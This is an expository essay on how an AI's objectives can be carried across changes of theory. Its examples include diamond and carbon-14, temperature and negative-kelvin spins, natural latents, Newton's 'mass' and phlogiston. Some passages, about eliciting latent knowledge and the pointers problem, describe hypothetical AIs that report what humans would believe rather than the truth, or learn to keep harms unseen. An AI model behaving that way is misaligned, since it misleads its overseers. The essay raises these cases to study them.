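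Suppose a repair works and the agent now looks for nuclei with six protons. It will notice that these nuclei vary in their number of neutrons. Most have six, but carbon-14 has eight. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it is heavier and radioactive, and half of any sample turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years. The programmers who wrote "type 6" didn't know that neutrons existed, so they had no view on whether carbon-14 should count.

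Yudkowsky's definition allows any number of neutrons, so carbon-14 counts as carbon. The companion article on the same website describes the same simple goal, but its example of a search for carbon looks for six particles of one kind near six of a second kind and six of a third. That pattern fits only carbon-12, so it excludes carbon-14 as well as carbon-13, which makes up about 1 percent of natural carbon.

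Someone filling an ordinary order for diamonds could ask what they were for. A jeweller would not want a radioactive ring, while a maker of saw blades might care mainly about hardness. The diamond maximizer has no further purpose to consult. Yudkowsky chose its goal because the definition seemed to settle every case, so there is nothing else to consult when it doesn't.

Arbital compares carbon-14 to chimpanzees. People formed the category "person" around whole human minds, then learned that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. A chimpanzee has a smaller frontal cortex than a human and no recursive language, but it can plan and feel empathy. Even if everyone agrees on these facts, any definition of "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities will include or exclude chimpanzees, and thereby imply how much to care about them. Whoever writes the definition is therefore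 making a moral decision, even if it looks technical.

A partial solution is to rebind the goal to the clear cases, such as carbon-12, and refer the unclear ones to people. *Eliciting latent knowledge* also concentrates on clear cases. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake has plainly stolen it. If someone instead replaces its atoms one by one with other carbon atoms over many years, it is much less clear whether they have stolen it, and the paper sets such cases aside.

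This is reasonable for a guard, which will seldom meet the slow thief, but riskier for a maximizer, which looks for the easiest thing to make that counts as diamond, just as a producer paid for a merged category supplies its cheapest member. If some dubious form of carbon is easy to make, the maximizer will make a great deal of it unless it asks first.

Researchers also disagree about whether the edge cases have a right answer. In the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, one side argues that if there is no true boundary between diamond and everything else, nobody can guarantee that a machine will respect it. The other side replies that assuming such a boundary means assuming that someone has already done the hard part, extending our intuitions about diamond to every possible case, and this seems right for carbon-14.

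### Rescuing a utility function

People also discover that the things they value have unexpected parts. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* proposes that if X turns out to consist of Y, you should feel about Y as you felt about X, unless you have some other reason to change your mind.

The article describes people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. They could conclude that warmth was an illusion and nothing they cared about exists, or that warmth was this motion all along and they have lost nothing. To see which reaction makes sense, they can ask what they would have valued if they had grown up knowing the physics and nobody had suggested it was upsetting.

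Consistency alone can't settle the matter. Someone who has stopped caring about warmth and someone who cares about the motion of particles are both consistent, and neither has any reason to adopt the other's values. Arbital's argument appeals to people who are still confused and would rather not end up valuing nothing. AIXI-atomic isn't confused, since its utility function covers every world it can consider. Its programmers couldn't persuade it to adopt the rescue, so they would have to build the rescue in beforehand.

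The default is less clear when a concept splits. If people had thought the heat of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace were the same thing, learning physics would show them that these are two things. They might then keep valuing both, or decide that they had only ever cared about the fireplace.

Looking for the nearest counterpart of an old concept can also be a mistake. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid made warmth good. The closest thing in modern physics might be electricity, but it would be absurd for them to start valuing electricity. They would do better to return to the liking for warmth they had before the theory. Arbital calls this "rewind and rescue", and applies it to people who defined goodness as whatever God wants and then stopped believing in God. They could return to the moral feelings they had before they adopted that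 theory, without looking for a substitute for God.

Rewinding can discard good ideas, because some of them have mistakes in their history. Arbital's example is the belief that all thinking beings have rights, which may come partly from the belief that God created all souls equal. A person who rejected every moral idea with a factual error behind it might lose this one too. Arbital leaves open how far back to rewind.

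### Ontological crises in people

In *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, Wei Dai doubts that loss of faith, LessWrong's human example of an ontological crisis, is a severe one. A believer's world contains gods, a self, other people and "dumb matter", and removing the gods leaves the rest unchanged. Pärnpuu's example of a Christian who loses her faith fits this view, since she may still want to help the poor and find a new reason for doing so.

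One reader objected that some believers might rank God's displeasure above all else. Without God, considerations they had always ignored would decide everything. Such a believer might also get stuck like AIXI-atomic, because even the slightest chance she gave to God's existence would outweigh all her other concerns.

Wei Dai thinks physics presents a more serious crisis. In everyday thinking, pain is like a label attached to a person, and being selfish means favouring the object labelled "self". A list of particles and their positions has no such labels. Wei Dai doubts that people can keep relying on everyday concepts if minds can one day be copied or merged. A selfish person with a thousand copies, for example, would have to decide which ones counted as "self".

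He doubts that a good translation has to exist, partly because many people dislike arbitrariness in morality. Evolution put our everyday concepts together haphazardly, so every translation might seem too arbitrary to accept. But a concept can be arbitrary in borderline cases without being arbitrary throughout. There may be no principled way to decide whether carbon-14 should count, but that is no reason to doubt that an ordinary diamond does.

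### Agents that learn their goals

A commenter on Arbital's article argued that the whole problem arises from the toy example. Because diamond is so simple, people are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and define diamond within it, an approach the commenter thought everyone already agreed would not work for realistic goals. In the commenter's view, an agent that learns what "programmer" means from experience can repeat the process after its model of physics changes. More likely, its beliefs about what the word refers to will adjust along with its other beliefs. According to the commenter, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised the same objection.

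Children learn to recognize diamonds without knowing about nuclei, and a chemistry lesson doesn't make them forget. This is a good objection to AIXI-atomic, which goes wrong because its programmers tied its goal to one fixed format. But learning from examples is reliable only for cases that resemble the examples. Suppose people train an AI that guards a diamond in a vault to report whether the diamond is still there. "The diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" give the same answer in every example that people label correctly. The answers differ when somebody tampers with the cameras in a way that people can't detect. *Eliciting latent knowledge* says this problem differs mostly in framing from the older problem of agents that change their ontologies.

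How serious the problem is for learning systems depends partly on whether their concepts resemble ours. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, discusses the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which implies that most human concepts have a faithful and reasonably short translation into a powerful AI's concepts. Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis, but gives him only about a 10 to 20 percent chance of being right.

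The first commenter on Wentworth's essay would not be surprised to find recognizable thoughts about electrons in an AI, but expects much larger differences in concepts that depend on the thinker's own makeup. For example, an AI that never experiences effort may have no concept of "easy to understand". The commenter puts human values in this group. Another commenter disagreed, arguing that an AI that has to predict people will need a good model of what they value. Both could be right, since an AI might model human values accurately and still not share them.

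If the first reply is right, diamond is an unusually easy test. A system that learned the concept from examples could probably keep it through a revolution in physics, but that would be weak evidence that it could do the same for "wellbeing" or "consent". *Ontological Crises* (2018) makes the related complaint that writers on the subject usually pick examples where it is fairly obvious how people would want to resolve the crisis.

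## Temperature and the conditions under which a concept survives

Temperature survived a change of theory about as well as any concept has. Thermodynamics, the nineteenth-century science of heat and work, used it without mentioning molecules. Statistical mechanics later explained the same boilers and gases through the behaviour of huge numbers of particles, and its basic terms, such as position, speed and energy, do not include temperature. Thermometers were still useful, and an order such as "keep the sample below 300 kelvin" (about 27 °C, on a scale whose zero is absolute zero) still made sense. Yet physicists can now prepare samples with negative kelvin temperatures, which satisfy this order as written even though they are hotter than any furnace.

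### Bridge laws

The philosopher Ernest Nagel used heat as an example of *reduction*, by which he meant deriving one theory's laws from another's. Other philosophers have understood reduction as translation or explanation, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When the old theory has terms that the new one lacks, Nagel required assumptions, which philosophers call *bridge laws*, that connect each missing term to something the new theory describes. The old laws must then follow logically from the new theory plus the bridge laws.

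The textbook case is an ideal gas, whose molecules take up no room and don't attract one another. For a standard quantity of it, containing N molecules, thermodynamics has the law

PV = RT

where P is pressure, V is volume, T is temperature and R is a constant. Mechanics, applied to molecules bouncing off the walls, gives

PV = (2/3)Nu

where u is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule. The bridge law is u = (3/2)kT, where k = R/N. Substituting it into the mechanical equation yields PV = RT.

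The same bridge law lets an engineer restate an order. At 300 kelvin, u is about 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so "below 300 kelvin" becomes "mean kinetic energy below 6.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule". The law works as a crosswalk with a single row, which can be read in both directions. But according to Anderson's *The Reduction of Theories*, Nagel warned that a reduction alters or extends the way people use key terms.

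How well a bridge law protects an objective depends on whether it states an identity or a correlation. Light waves *are* electromagnetic waves, so nobody can have one without the other. Other bridge laws state only that two quantities go together under certain conditions, and an objective restated in terms of the new quantity goes wrong when those conditions fail. The law linking gas temperature to mean kinetic energy seems to be of this kind. The philosopher Needham, who defends part of Nagel's account, argues that an adequate reducing theory must include all the conditions the derivation needs, and that gas temperature then does not reduce to mean kinetic energy. Such conditions are easy to overlook. For example, loading a gas cylinder onto a fast train raises the kinetic energy of its molecules relative to the ground but doesn't warm the gas.

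### Many ways to be hot

The philosopher Jerry Fodor raised a more general objection, known as *multiple realization*. A simple bridge law requires that whatever has the old property also has the new one, and vice versa. But humans and chimpanzees can both be in pain although their brains differ, so there may be no single physical description that covers every case of pain and nothing else.

Pärnpuu lists the molecular theory of heat among the easy cases, where a bridge law is enough, and treats multiple realization as a harder problem. Temperature belongs in both groups. In a gas it is realized by the motion of freely moving molecules, in a crystal mainly by atoms vibrating in place, and the radiation inside an oven has a temperature without containing any molecules.

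The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* lists two replies that apply here. "Local reduction" splits the old concept into several, such as temperature-in-gases and temperature-in-crystals, each with its own bridge law. The "disjunctive move" keeps one concept and equates it with a long list joined by "or". An objective could survive either for the materials on the list, but neither covers a material nobody has listed yet.

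Physicists found something better, a definition that does not mention any particular material. Let E be a body's energy and S its entropy, which is k times the natural logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements the body could be in. Then

1/T = dS/dE

The more a little extra energy multiplies the number of a body's possible arrangements, the colder the body is. For an ideal gas, this definition gives the same temperature as the bridge law.

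### Hotter than any positive temperature

The general definition also produces temperatures that nobody had in mind. Consider a large collection of spins, tiny magnets that can point along a magnetic field or against it. Pointing against the field costs an energy ε. If a share p of the spins points against it, counting the arrangements gives

1/T = (k/ε) ln((1 − p)/p)

When no spins point against the field, there is only one arrangement. The number of arrangements grows until half the spins point against the field, then shrinks to one when they all do. Past the halfway point, adding energy lowers the entropy, so dS/dE and T are both negative. An ideal gas never reaches such a point because its molecules can always go faster.

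Suppose ε is such that the spins are at 100 kelvin when a quarter of them point against the field.

| Share against the field | T (kelvin) | 1/T | Is T below 300? | Is 1/T above 1/300? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100 | 0.0100 | yes | yes |
| 40% | 271 | 0.0037 | yes | yes |
| 49% | 2,746 | 0.0004 | no | no |
| 51% | −2,746 | −0.0004 | yes | no |
| 75% | −100 | −0.0100 | yes | no |

Each row holds more energy than the one above it and is hotter. The spins in the last row, at −100 kelvin, are hotter than even a gas at a million kelvin. If the two are in contact and some energy passes from the spins to the gas, both gain possible arrangements. Both entropies rise, so the energy flows that way. The spins would heat anything at a positive temperature, however high, because any such body gains arrangements when it gains energy. Ordinary lasers depend on inverted populations like this one.

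An engineer who ordered "below 300 kelvin" to stop the sample from heating its surroundings would not want the last two rows, but both satisfy the wording. Every row satisfies the version about mean kinetic energy, because these idealized spins don't move. "Keep 1/T above 1/300" gives the right answer for every row. Physicists sometimes call 1/T, up to a constant, "coldness", and it falls smoothly through zero where T jumps from plus to minus infinity. The three wordings agree on every ideal gas at equilibrium, so checking old gas records would not have shown which one to choose.

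A different purpose might favour a different wording. In some crystals, the spins of the atomic nuclei can have a negative temperature while the atoms around them vibrate at room temperature. If the limit is meant to keep the crystal from melting, the vibrations matter, and the nuclear spins usually hold too little energy to warm the crystal noticeably.

### When a translation has to exist

A bridge law connects two existing theories, but someone setting an objective today doesn't yet have the later theory. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when someone can be sure in advance that a concept will have a counterpart in the later theory. It may not have one, because two models can make identical predictions with entirely different internal parts, a point the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous.

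Wentworth and Lorell's setting has two agents, Alice and Bob, who can stand for the old theory and the new one. Both observe two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. Each has a model with a *latent variable*, a quantity that the agent doesn't observe but uses to explain the observations. Alice and Bob are assumed to assign the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂, though their latents may be quite different.

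They also assume that each agent's latent *mediates* between the observations, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent once the latent Λ has a known value:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

A die's bias mediates between its rolls. Early rolls help someone predict later ones only by revealing the bias, so they don't help someone who already knows it.

The other property they need is *redundancy*. A latent is redundant if each observation alone determines its value, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. In a photograph of a bicycle, for instance, any small patch of the frame shows the frame's colour.

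Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant variable. For variables with finitely many values, the proof is a short argument by contradiction. Suppose M is a mediator, R is redundant, and some value of M is compatible with R being either red or blue. Given that value, X₁ might be a patch that implies red, and X₂ a patch that implies blue. Since the two observations are independent given M, both could happen at once. They would then imply different colours for R, which redundancy rules out, so M must determine R.

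A *natural latent* is a variable that is both a mediator and redundant. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, and Bob's is a mediator by assumption, so Bob's determines Alice's whatever else Bob believes. There must be a function g such that

Alice's latent = g(Bob's latent)

The converse also holds. Alice doesn't know which mediator Bob will use. He could use X₁ itself, because X₂ gives no further information about X₁ once he knows X₁. To guarantee a translation in that case, Alice's latent has to be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her latent has to be a function of X₂ as well, which makes it redundant. Therefore, if Alice's latent mediates, she can guarantee a translation if and only if it is natural. The mediation condition is needed because a constant can always be translated, even when it doesn't mediate.

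The function g maps the new concepts to the old ones, the same direction as de Blanc's table for the corridor. If U is an objective stated in terms of Alice's latent, then U(g(Bob's latent)) applies it in Bob's model by translating his latent back into hers. There is a proof that this translation exists.

### A gas and two thousand coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell's main physical example is a gas at equilibrium in a fixed container. Let X₁ and X₂ be the detailed molecular states of two chunks of gas some distance apart, each containing a great many molecules. Measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature is nearly redundant. Temperature is also close to a mediator, because molecular collisions are chaotic and the details of one chunk give almost no information about the other beyond their shared temperature. If a physicist explains the similarity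 between the chunks by the total energy in the container, or by a full record of how somebody heated it, that model also determines the temperature.

"Nearly" needs a measure. Wentworth and Lorell use bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The redundancy error is the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing just one observation. The mediation error is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and those that would hold if the latent made the observations exactly independent. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem again using only standard inequalities about information. In that form, with H(R | M) for the uncertainty about R that remains once M is known, the result is

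H(R | M) ≤ mediation error + redundancy error from X₁ + redundancy error from X₂

The errors add up instead of multiplying, so small failures of the conditions cause only a small failure of the translation.

In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin in two batches of 1,000 and records the median of each, which is heads or tails depending on which came up more often. At the start, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The median is only approximately redundant, because the batches can disagree if the coin is nearly fair. Wentworth and Lorell compute an error of 0.058 bits, and a rough check gives about the same size. 1,000 flips determine the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is in doubt mainly when the bias is within that distance of one half. This range covers about 6 percent of the possible biases,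 and within it the median is uncertain by up to one bit.

If we count the error once for each batch, the theorem implies that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. But Carol calculated this median from the first batch, so the first batch determines it exactly. One of the two errors is therefore zero, which tightens the bound to 0.058 bits.

These are averages over the coins Carol expects, and an objective can change which coins turn up. Suppose a buyer pays for every coin whose median is heads, and barely biased coins are the cheapest to make. The supplier will then deliver coins from the doubtful zone, where the median is nearly a matter of luck. The average error was small only because such coins were rare. Similarly, the 80 percent share in a merged category held only until somebody was paid to change it.

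Wentworth and Lorell's bound also gets worse as the number of observations grows. For 1,000 rolls of a die, they recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two large observations instead of counting each roll separately.

### Which temperature did the theorem save?

If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each one's latent determines the other's, so the two match one to one. Celsius and kelvin match in this way, as do T, 1/T and mean kinetic energy for an ideal gas. The theorem treats these as the same latent under different labels.

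The labels matter for the spins. An agent that learned about temperature from gases might store it in any of these forms, and each has a faithful translation for every gas. The theorem doesn't determine which form to use when applying the 300-kelvin limit to a spin sample, because the observations on which Alice and Bob agreed included no spin samples. In the crystal, there is also more than one latent to choose from. Two chunks of vibrating atoms share one natural latent and two groups of nuclear spins share another, so what used to be a single temperature is now two.

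### Theories that predict different things

The assumption of equal predictions is less restrictive than it seems, because Alice and Bob need to agree only about X₁ and X₂ and can disagree about everything else. This leaves room for the usual reason people adopt a new theory, which is that it predicts something the old one got wrong. For example, someone who uses Newton's mechanics and someone who uses Einstein's have almost the same expectations about a falling apple.

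Even if two agents' natural latents very nearly satisfy the conditions, one may not be recoverable from the other. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives an example in which X₁ is a random million-bit string sent through a channel and X₂ is the string that comes out. Alice is nearly certain that the channel works and that the strings are identical. Bob is nearly certain that it is broken and that they are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, roughly one in a quadrillion, so about 50 bits of evidence would change either one's mind, which is little compared with the million bits in the string. Both latents satisfy the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit, but Alice's is the whole string and Bob's is empty, so hers cannot be recovered from his.

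The example is less damaging than it looks from the numbers. Looking once at the two strings would almost always show which agent was right, so the predictions are close only by a measure on which 50 bits is small. The essay suggests that another measure might suit the problem better. One commenter doubted that the result was undesirable, since a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can rightly make researchers reorganize a whole field, and their concepts ought to change with it. Another thought that a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses separate, each with its own latent, instead of looking for one latent to fit the mixture.

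The essay also describes a partial repair, in which Alice and Bob build their latents by a standard recipe that redraws each observation at random, conditional on the others. Their latents still differ by about a million bits, but Alice and Bob now agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the strings. An addition to the essay proves a general bound for this recipe, though the bound loosens as the number of variables grows.

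### Concepts that are only partly shared

An exact natural latent exists only if some feature can be computed with certainty from either observation, and knowing that feature makes the observations independent. A little noise can break this condition. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (2026) takes a fair coin toss and a copy of it, but replaces the copy with an unrelated toss one time in a hundred. The information the two results carry about each other falls only from 1 bit to 0.955 bits, but the amount that can be computed with certainty from either result falls from 1 bit to zero.

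A sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), calculates how close anyone can get to a natural latent when the two observations are jointly Gaussian, meaning that they follow a two-dimensional bell curve with correlation ρ. It measures redundancy by how much the other observation would add to what one observation already reveals about the latent. If the latent explains the whole correlation, then for at least one observer this missing part is no smaller than

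½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits

At a correlation of 0.9, that is 0.46 bits. It approaches half a bit as the observations become nearly identical, but is zero if they are exactly identical. Allowing the latent to leave some of the correlation unexplained reduces the missing part, but for nearly identical observations the larger of the two errors never falls below about 0.2 bits.

The half bit also appears with dice. If Alice and Bob each roll the same biased die many times, Bob's rolls double the data available to Alice. This halves the variance of her estimate of the bias, which reduces her uncertainty by half a bit no matter how many rolls she started with. Wentworth and Lorell call the bias an approximate natural latent for two long runs, but by this measure the approximation stops improving as the runs get longer. This hardly matters for most objectives, because the missing half bit concerns the last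 digit that a measurement can resolve, and an order to stay below 300 kelvin, for example, will seldom depend on that digit.

*Introduction* (2026), the opening essay of the same series, previews a result that could matter more. When observers share many features to different degrees, the best shared concept keeps the strongly shared features and drops the weakly shared ones entirely. An objective that depended on a weakly shared feature would then lose that feature. The essay states that the world is not even approximately Gaussian, so the result is a suggestion about realistic concepts, not yet a prediction.

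The Gaussian results use a looser measure of redundancy that allows a latent to be partly random, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's theorem concerns latents that the observations nearly determine. In 2026, Lorell used AI models to help produce a machine-checked proof that whenever two observations have a latent of the looser kind, they also have one of the stricter kind, with a total error at most 1,771 times as large. Others soon reduced the factor to 96. A total error of 0.01 bits under the loose definition therefore guarantees only that the total error under the strict one is at most 0.96 bits, although numerical tests suggest that the true factor is nearer to 2.

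Factor models in psychology include a mediator that is not redundant, a hidden trait such as verbal ability that accounts for the correlations between test scores. But Peeters (2026), in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation*, stresses that the values of such factors remain indefinite even when researchers know how many factors there are and have resolved the other usual ambiguities. If a school promised extra help to pupils below a certain level of the trait, it could not be sure that a later model would pick out the same pupils.

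The example of the tank that holds either medicine or water falls further short of the theorem's condition. No observation in the robot's old model distinguished the two liquids, so "medicine" was not redundant and the theorem does not cover it.

### What people's values refer to

Even when g exists, the theorem doesn't identify it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which latents. Knowing that an answer exists helps someone searching for it, but de Blanc's method at least produced a table.

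The search matters because of a problem Wentworth had described earlier, in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He argues that the inputs to people's values are latent variables in their own models of the world. People care about trees, cars and other people, all of which they infer from what they see and hear. They also care about how these things really are, not just about their own estimates. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be happy, even if they never find out whether she is.

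Suppose an AI tries to learn what people want by asking them to rank pictures of possible worlds. People rank a world low if its news photographs show mass graves. They give an ordinary rank to a world where the killings never reach the news, because they can't see anything wrong with it. The AI may conclude that people want massacres kept quiet. It should optimize for what is actually happening, but that phrase has to mean something in the AI's own model. If the AI adopts the human's model, it also adopts the human's mistakes. Wentworth's extreme example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts, which corresponds to nothing in an accurate model.

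He therefore asks which things in the world or in another agent's model, if any, correspond to the latents in a person's model, and what "correspond" should mean. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) offers natural latents as a tool for this. They suit a concept like "tree" because examining one tree reveals a good deal about others, so even an alien with a very different model would have reason to notice the pattern. There is also some evidence that trained neural networks learn many of the same concepts as people.

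The tool is weaker for much of what people value most because, as a commenter on the 2025 paper pointed out, ordinary sensors often come nowhere near determining it. Any chunk of a gas is enough to determine its temperature, but a smile can hide pain, and a stranger's happiness may leave few traces that others can read. Such states may not be redundant across the available observations, in which case no guarantee applies. Better instruments might help by adding observations that do reveal these states, just as chilling the tank eventually distinguished the two liquids.

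Another commenter, replying to the essay on pointers, thought it was a mistake to look for one general rule for matching old concepts to new ones and impose it from outside, because people have their own preferences about how to handle a concept that fails. If two people stop believing in ghosts, one might stop leaving out food for them, while the other might continue, to honour the dead.

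## Mass and dephlogisticated air, two terms from superseded theories

Newton's word "mass" has more than one possible referent, unlike "ghost", which has nothing to refer to in an accurate model of the world. In *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), the philosopher Hartry Field argued that two quantities in Einstein's physics fit the word "mass" equally well, and that nothing in Newton's usage determines which one it refers to.

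In Einstein's special theory of relativity, a body has a *rest mass* m (also called "proper mass"), which stays the same however fast the body moves. Some physicists also speak of its *relativistic mass*, which is γm, where

γ = 1 / √(1 − v²/c²)

Here v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. For an airliner, the two masses differ by less than one part in a trillion, so nobody in Newton's time could have noticed the difference.

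Newton held that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity, and that its mass does not depend on its motion. In relativity, momentum is γmv, where m is rest mass and γm is relativistic mass. Newton's first claim is therefore true only of relativistic mass, and his second only of rest mass. Field concluded that Newton's word *partially denoted* both quantities and fully denoted neither. Partial denotation differs from ordinary ambiguity. A modern physicist who uses "mass" in both senses means one or the other on each occasion, but according to Field, there was never a fact about which one Newton meant.

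Many of Newton's sentences about mass are still true. To judge a sentence, Field replaces "mass" throughout with one candidate and then with the other. The sentence is true if both versions are true, and false if both are false. If one is true and the other false, it is neither. Suppose Newton had put an object on a balance and written that its mass was between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms. The object was at rest, so γ was 1 and both versions are true. "Momentum is mass times velocity" and "mass does not depend on motion" are each neither true nor false. But the claim that both hold is false, because each candidate makes one half of it false.

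### A limit of 1,000 kilograms

A regulation written by people who knew only Newton's physics might limit the mass of any craft to 1,000 kilograms. A craft with a rest mass of 900 kilograms, travelling at 0.6 of the speed of light, where γ is 1.25, would have a relativistic mass of 1,125 kilograms. It would comply if "mass" means rest mass but not if it means relativistic mass. By Field's rule, the statement that it complies is neither true nor false.

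Most craft are easier to judge. This one complies on both readings at any speed below about 0.44c, and a craft with a rest mass of 1,100 kilograms breaks the limit on both readings even at rest. Field's account therefore suggests a rule for carrying an objective over. An inspector should count the objective as satisfied if it is satisfied on every reading, and as violated if it is violated on every reading. Otherwise, the inspector should admit that the old wording doesn't settle the matter.

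A cautious operator could comply with every reading, but for a 900-kilogram craft this would amount to a new speed limit of 0.44c, which the regulation's drafters may never have wanted. Complying with every reading is also not always possible. If the rule required a mass of exactly 1,000 kilograms, no moving craft could satisfy both readings.

The reason for the limit might settle which mass is meant. If the limit protects a clamp that holds the parked craft, only rest mass matters. If it protects magnets that steer the moving craft around a bend, relativistic mass matters, because the sideways force must be γm times the acceleration. A tug that speeds the craft up along its direction of travel needs more force for the same acceleration, with a factor of γ³ instead of γ, according to Rivadulla (2004), *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*.

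| Speed | Rest mass (clamp) | γm (magnets) | γ³m (tug) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 kg | 900 kg | 900 kg |
| 0.3c | 900 kg | 943 kg | 1,037 kg |
| 0.6c | 900 kg | 1,125 kg | 1,758 kg |

Physicists once called γ³m "longitudinal mass". The tug's designers needed to limit this quantity, but it isn't among Field's candidates. At 0.3c the craft complies with the limit on both of Field's readings, yet the tug still can't handle it. His rule therefore depends on someone supplying the right candidates.

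The philosopher David Papineau raised a related worry in 1979. Field expected later science to split many current terms too, so "rest mass" might also turn out to be indeterminate. A sentence that is true on every current reading of its terms could then be false on a later one. If the sentence states a limit, this matters mainly for values near that limit. Any future theory will have to match what existing scales show for a parked craft, so it is unlikely to imply that a craft measured at 900 kilograms was really over 1,000.

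Other philosophers deny that such gaps exist. Field discusses their argument in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*. Either the craft's mass is over 1,000 kilograms or it isn't. If it is, that is a fact, and if it isn't, that is also a fact, so there must be a fact either way. Timothy Williamson accepts this reasoning for vague words such as "rich", and holds that there are facts in borderline cases that nobody can know. Field finds this unbelievable. If there were a hidden fact about what "mass" meant, an operator would have reason to estimate the odds and hedge, but if there is none, somebody has to decide what the limit will now be.

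### Did Newton mean rest mass all along?

John Earman and Arthur Fine argued in a 1977 reply to Field that Newton's term "mass" denoted rest mass. They accepted that a term could in principle partially denote two things, but not that Newton's did. They also denied that "mass" is ambiguous in modern physics.

Physicists' usage has moved toward their view. Okun (1989), in *The Concept of Mass*, argues that relativity has only one mass, the Newtonian one, which does not vary with velocity. In a 1948 letter that Rivadulla quotes, Einstein similarly advised speaking only of rest mass, because nobody could clearly define a mass that varies with velocity.

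Rivadulla supports Earman and Fine with an argument about what different observers measure. Observers moving at different speeds disagree about a body's energy E and its momentum p, but they all get the same result for

m = √(E²/c² − p²) / c

Newton thought of mass as a property of the body itself, and rest mass fits that description. If that is what he meant, the factor γ belongs to the formula for momentum, which he had slightly wrong. Rest mass can even keep the form of his formula, mass times velocity, because in four-dimensional spacetime energy and momentum together equal rest mass times a four-dimensional velocity. But then "velocity" changes its meaning instead of "mass".

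This is a good reason to use "mass" for rest mass now. It is weaker evidence about Newton's use of the word, because he relied on his formula for momentum as much as on the constancy of mass. Dropping the name "relativistic mass" also doesn't change the quantity, and the magnets still have to pull 1.25 times as hard.

Rest mass is also not additive, so a system's rest mass can differ from the sum of its parts' rest masses. Suppose the limit applies to the total mass of a pair of probes, each with a rest mass of 450 kilograms, that fly apart in opposite directions at 0.6c. Their momenta cancel, so p is zero, and the formula above gives the pair a rest mass of 1,125 kilograms. An inspector who adds the probes' rest masses gets 900 kilograms. In a passage that *Meaning spaces* quotes, Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, pointed to a difference of this kind: Newtonian mass is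 conserved, whereas Einsteinian mass can be converted into energy. Kuhn concluded that the two terms refer to different things, even at low speeds where both give the same measurements.

If Earman and Fine are right, we should carry the limit over by reading "mass" as rest mass everywhere. The lone craft then complies at any speed. An inspector would like this rule because it always gives an answer for a single body. But the magnets may still fail, since we can know what Newton's word referred to without knowing which property the engineers were worried about.

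### Priestley's gas

Chemists before the 1780s thought that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. They believed a candle in a sealed jar went out because the air could absorb no more of it, and that smelting worked because phlogiston passed from hot charcoal into the ore and turned it into metal.

In the 1770s, Joseph Priestley used a lens to heat the red calx of mercury, a powder now called mercuric oxide. He obtained mercury and a gas in which things burned more fiercely than in ordinary air. He reasoned that the calx had drawn phlogiston out of the air to become metal, so he named the gas, which was oxygen, "dephlogisticated air". Priestley breathed some himself and reported that his chest felt light and easy for a while afterwards.

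Suppose a physician who believed in phlogiston left instructions to make the air in a sickroom better to breathe by adding dephlogisticated air. A nurse today could follow them with a cylinder of oxygen, because the gas helps the patient even though the physician's theory of it was wrong.

An instruction to remove the phlogiston from a piece of metal is different, because there is no phlogiston. When a term turns out to refer to nothing, an objective that uses it becomes empty if it is a ban and impossible if it is a target. If a rule says that metal must contain no phlogiston, every piece of metal already complies. If a contract pays for each ounce of phlogiston removed, nobody will ever earn anything.

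The procedure behind an instruction to "remove phlogiston" from a metal may still be useful. Chemists did this by heating the metal in air, which produces a calx that someone might want, perhaps as a pigment. But heating would not help someone who wanted to remove phlogiston to make the metal lighter. The metal takes in oxygen and gives off nothing, so 100 grams of mercury make about 108 grams of calx.

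### One term with several ways of referring

Priestley seems to have been talking about something when he described breathing the gas, even though "air with its phlogiston removed" doesn't seem to describe oxygen. Philip Kitcher tried to account for both intuitions in 1978 by giving up the assumption that a term has one referent. He argued that each use of a term goes back to some event that attached the term to something, and he called the set of these events the term's *reference potential*.

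The reference potential of "dephlogisticated air" includes the occasion when the chemist Georg Stahl introduced "phlogiston" as the name of whatever burning gives off. Uses that go back to this event refer to nothing. It also includes Priestley's encounters with the gas, and uses that go back to those refer to oxygen. Scientists keep treating such a term as a single term because they believe that all the events involve the same thing. If they stop believing this, they have to revise some of their uses. Kitcher (1982) later presented the idea in more detail to explain how new theories refine the concepts of old ones.

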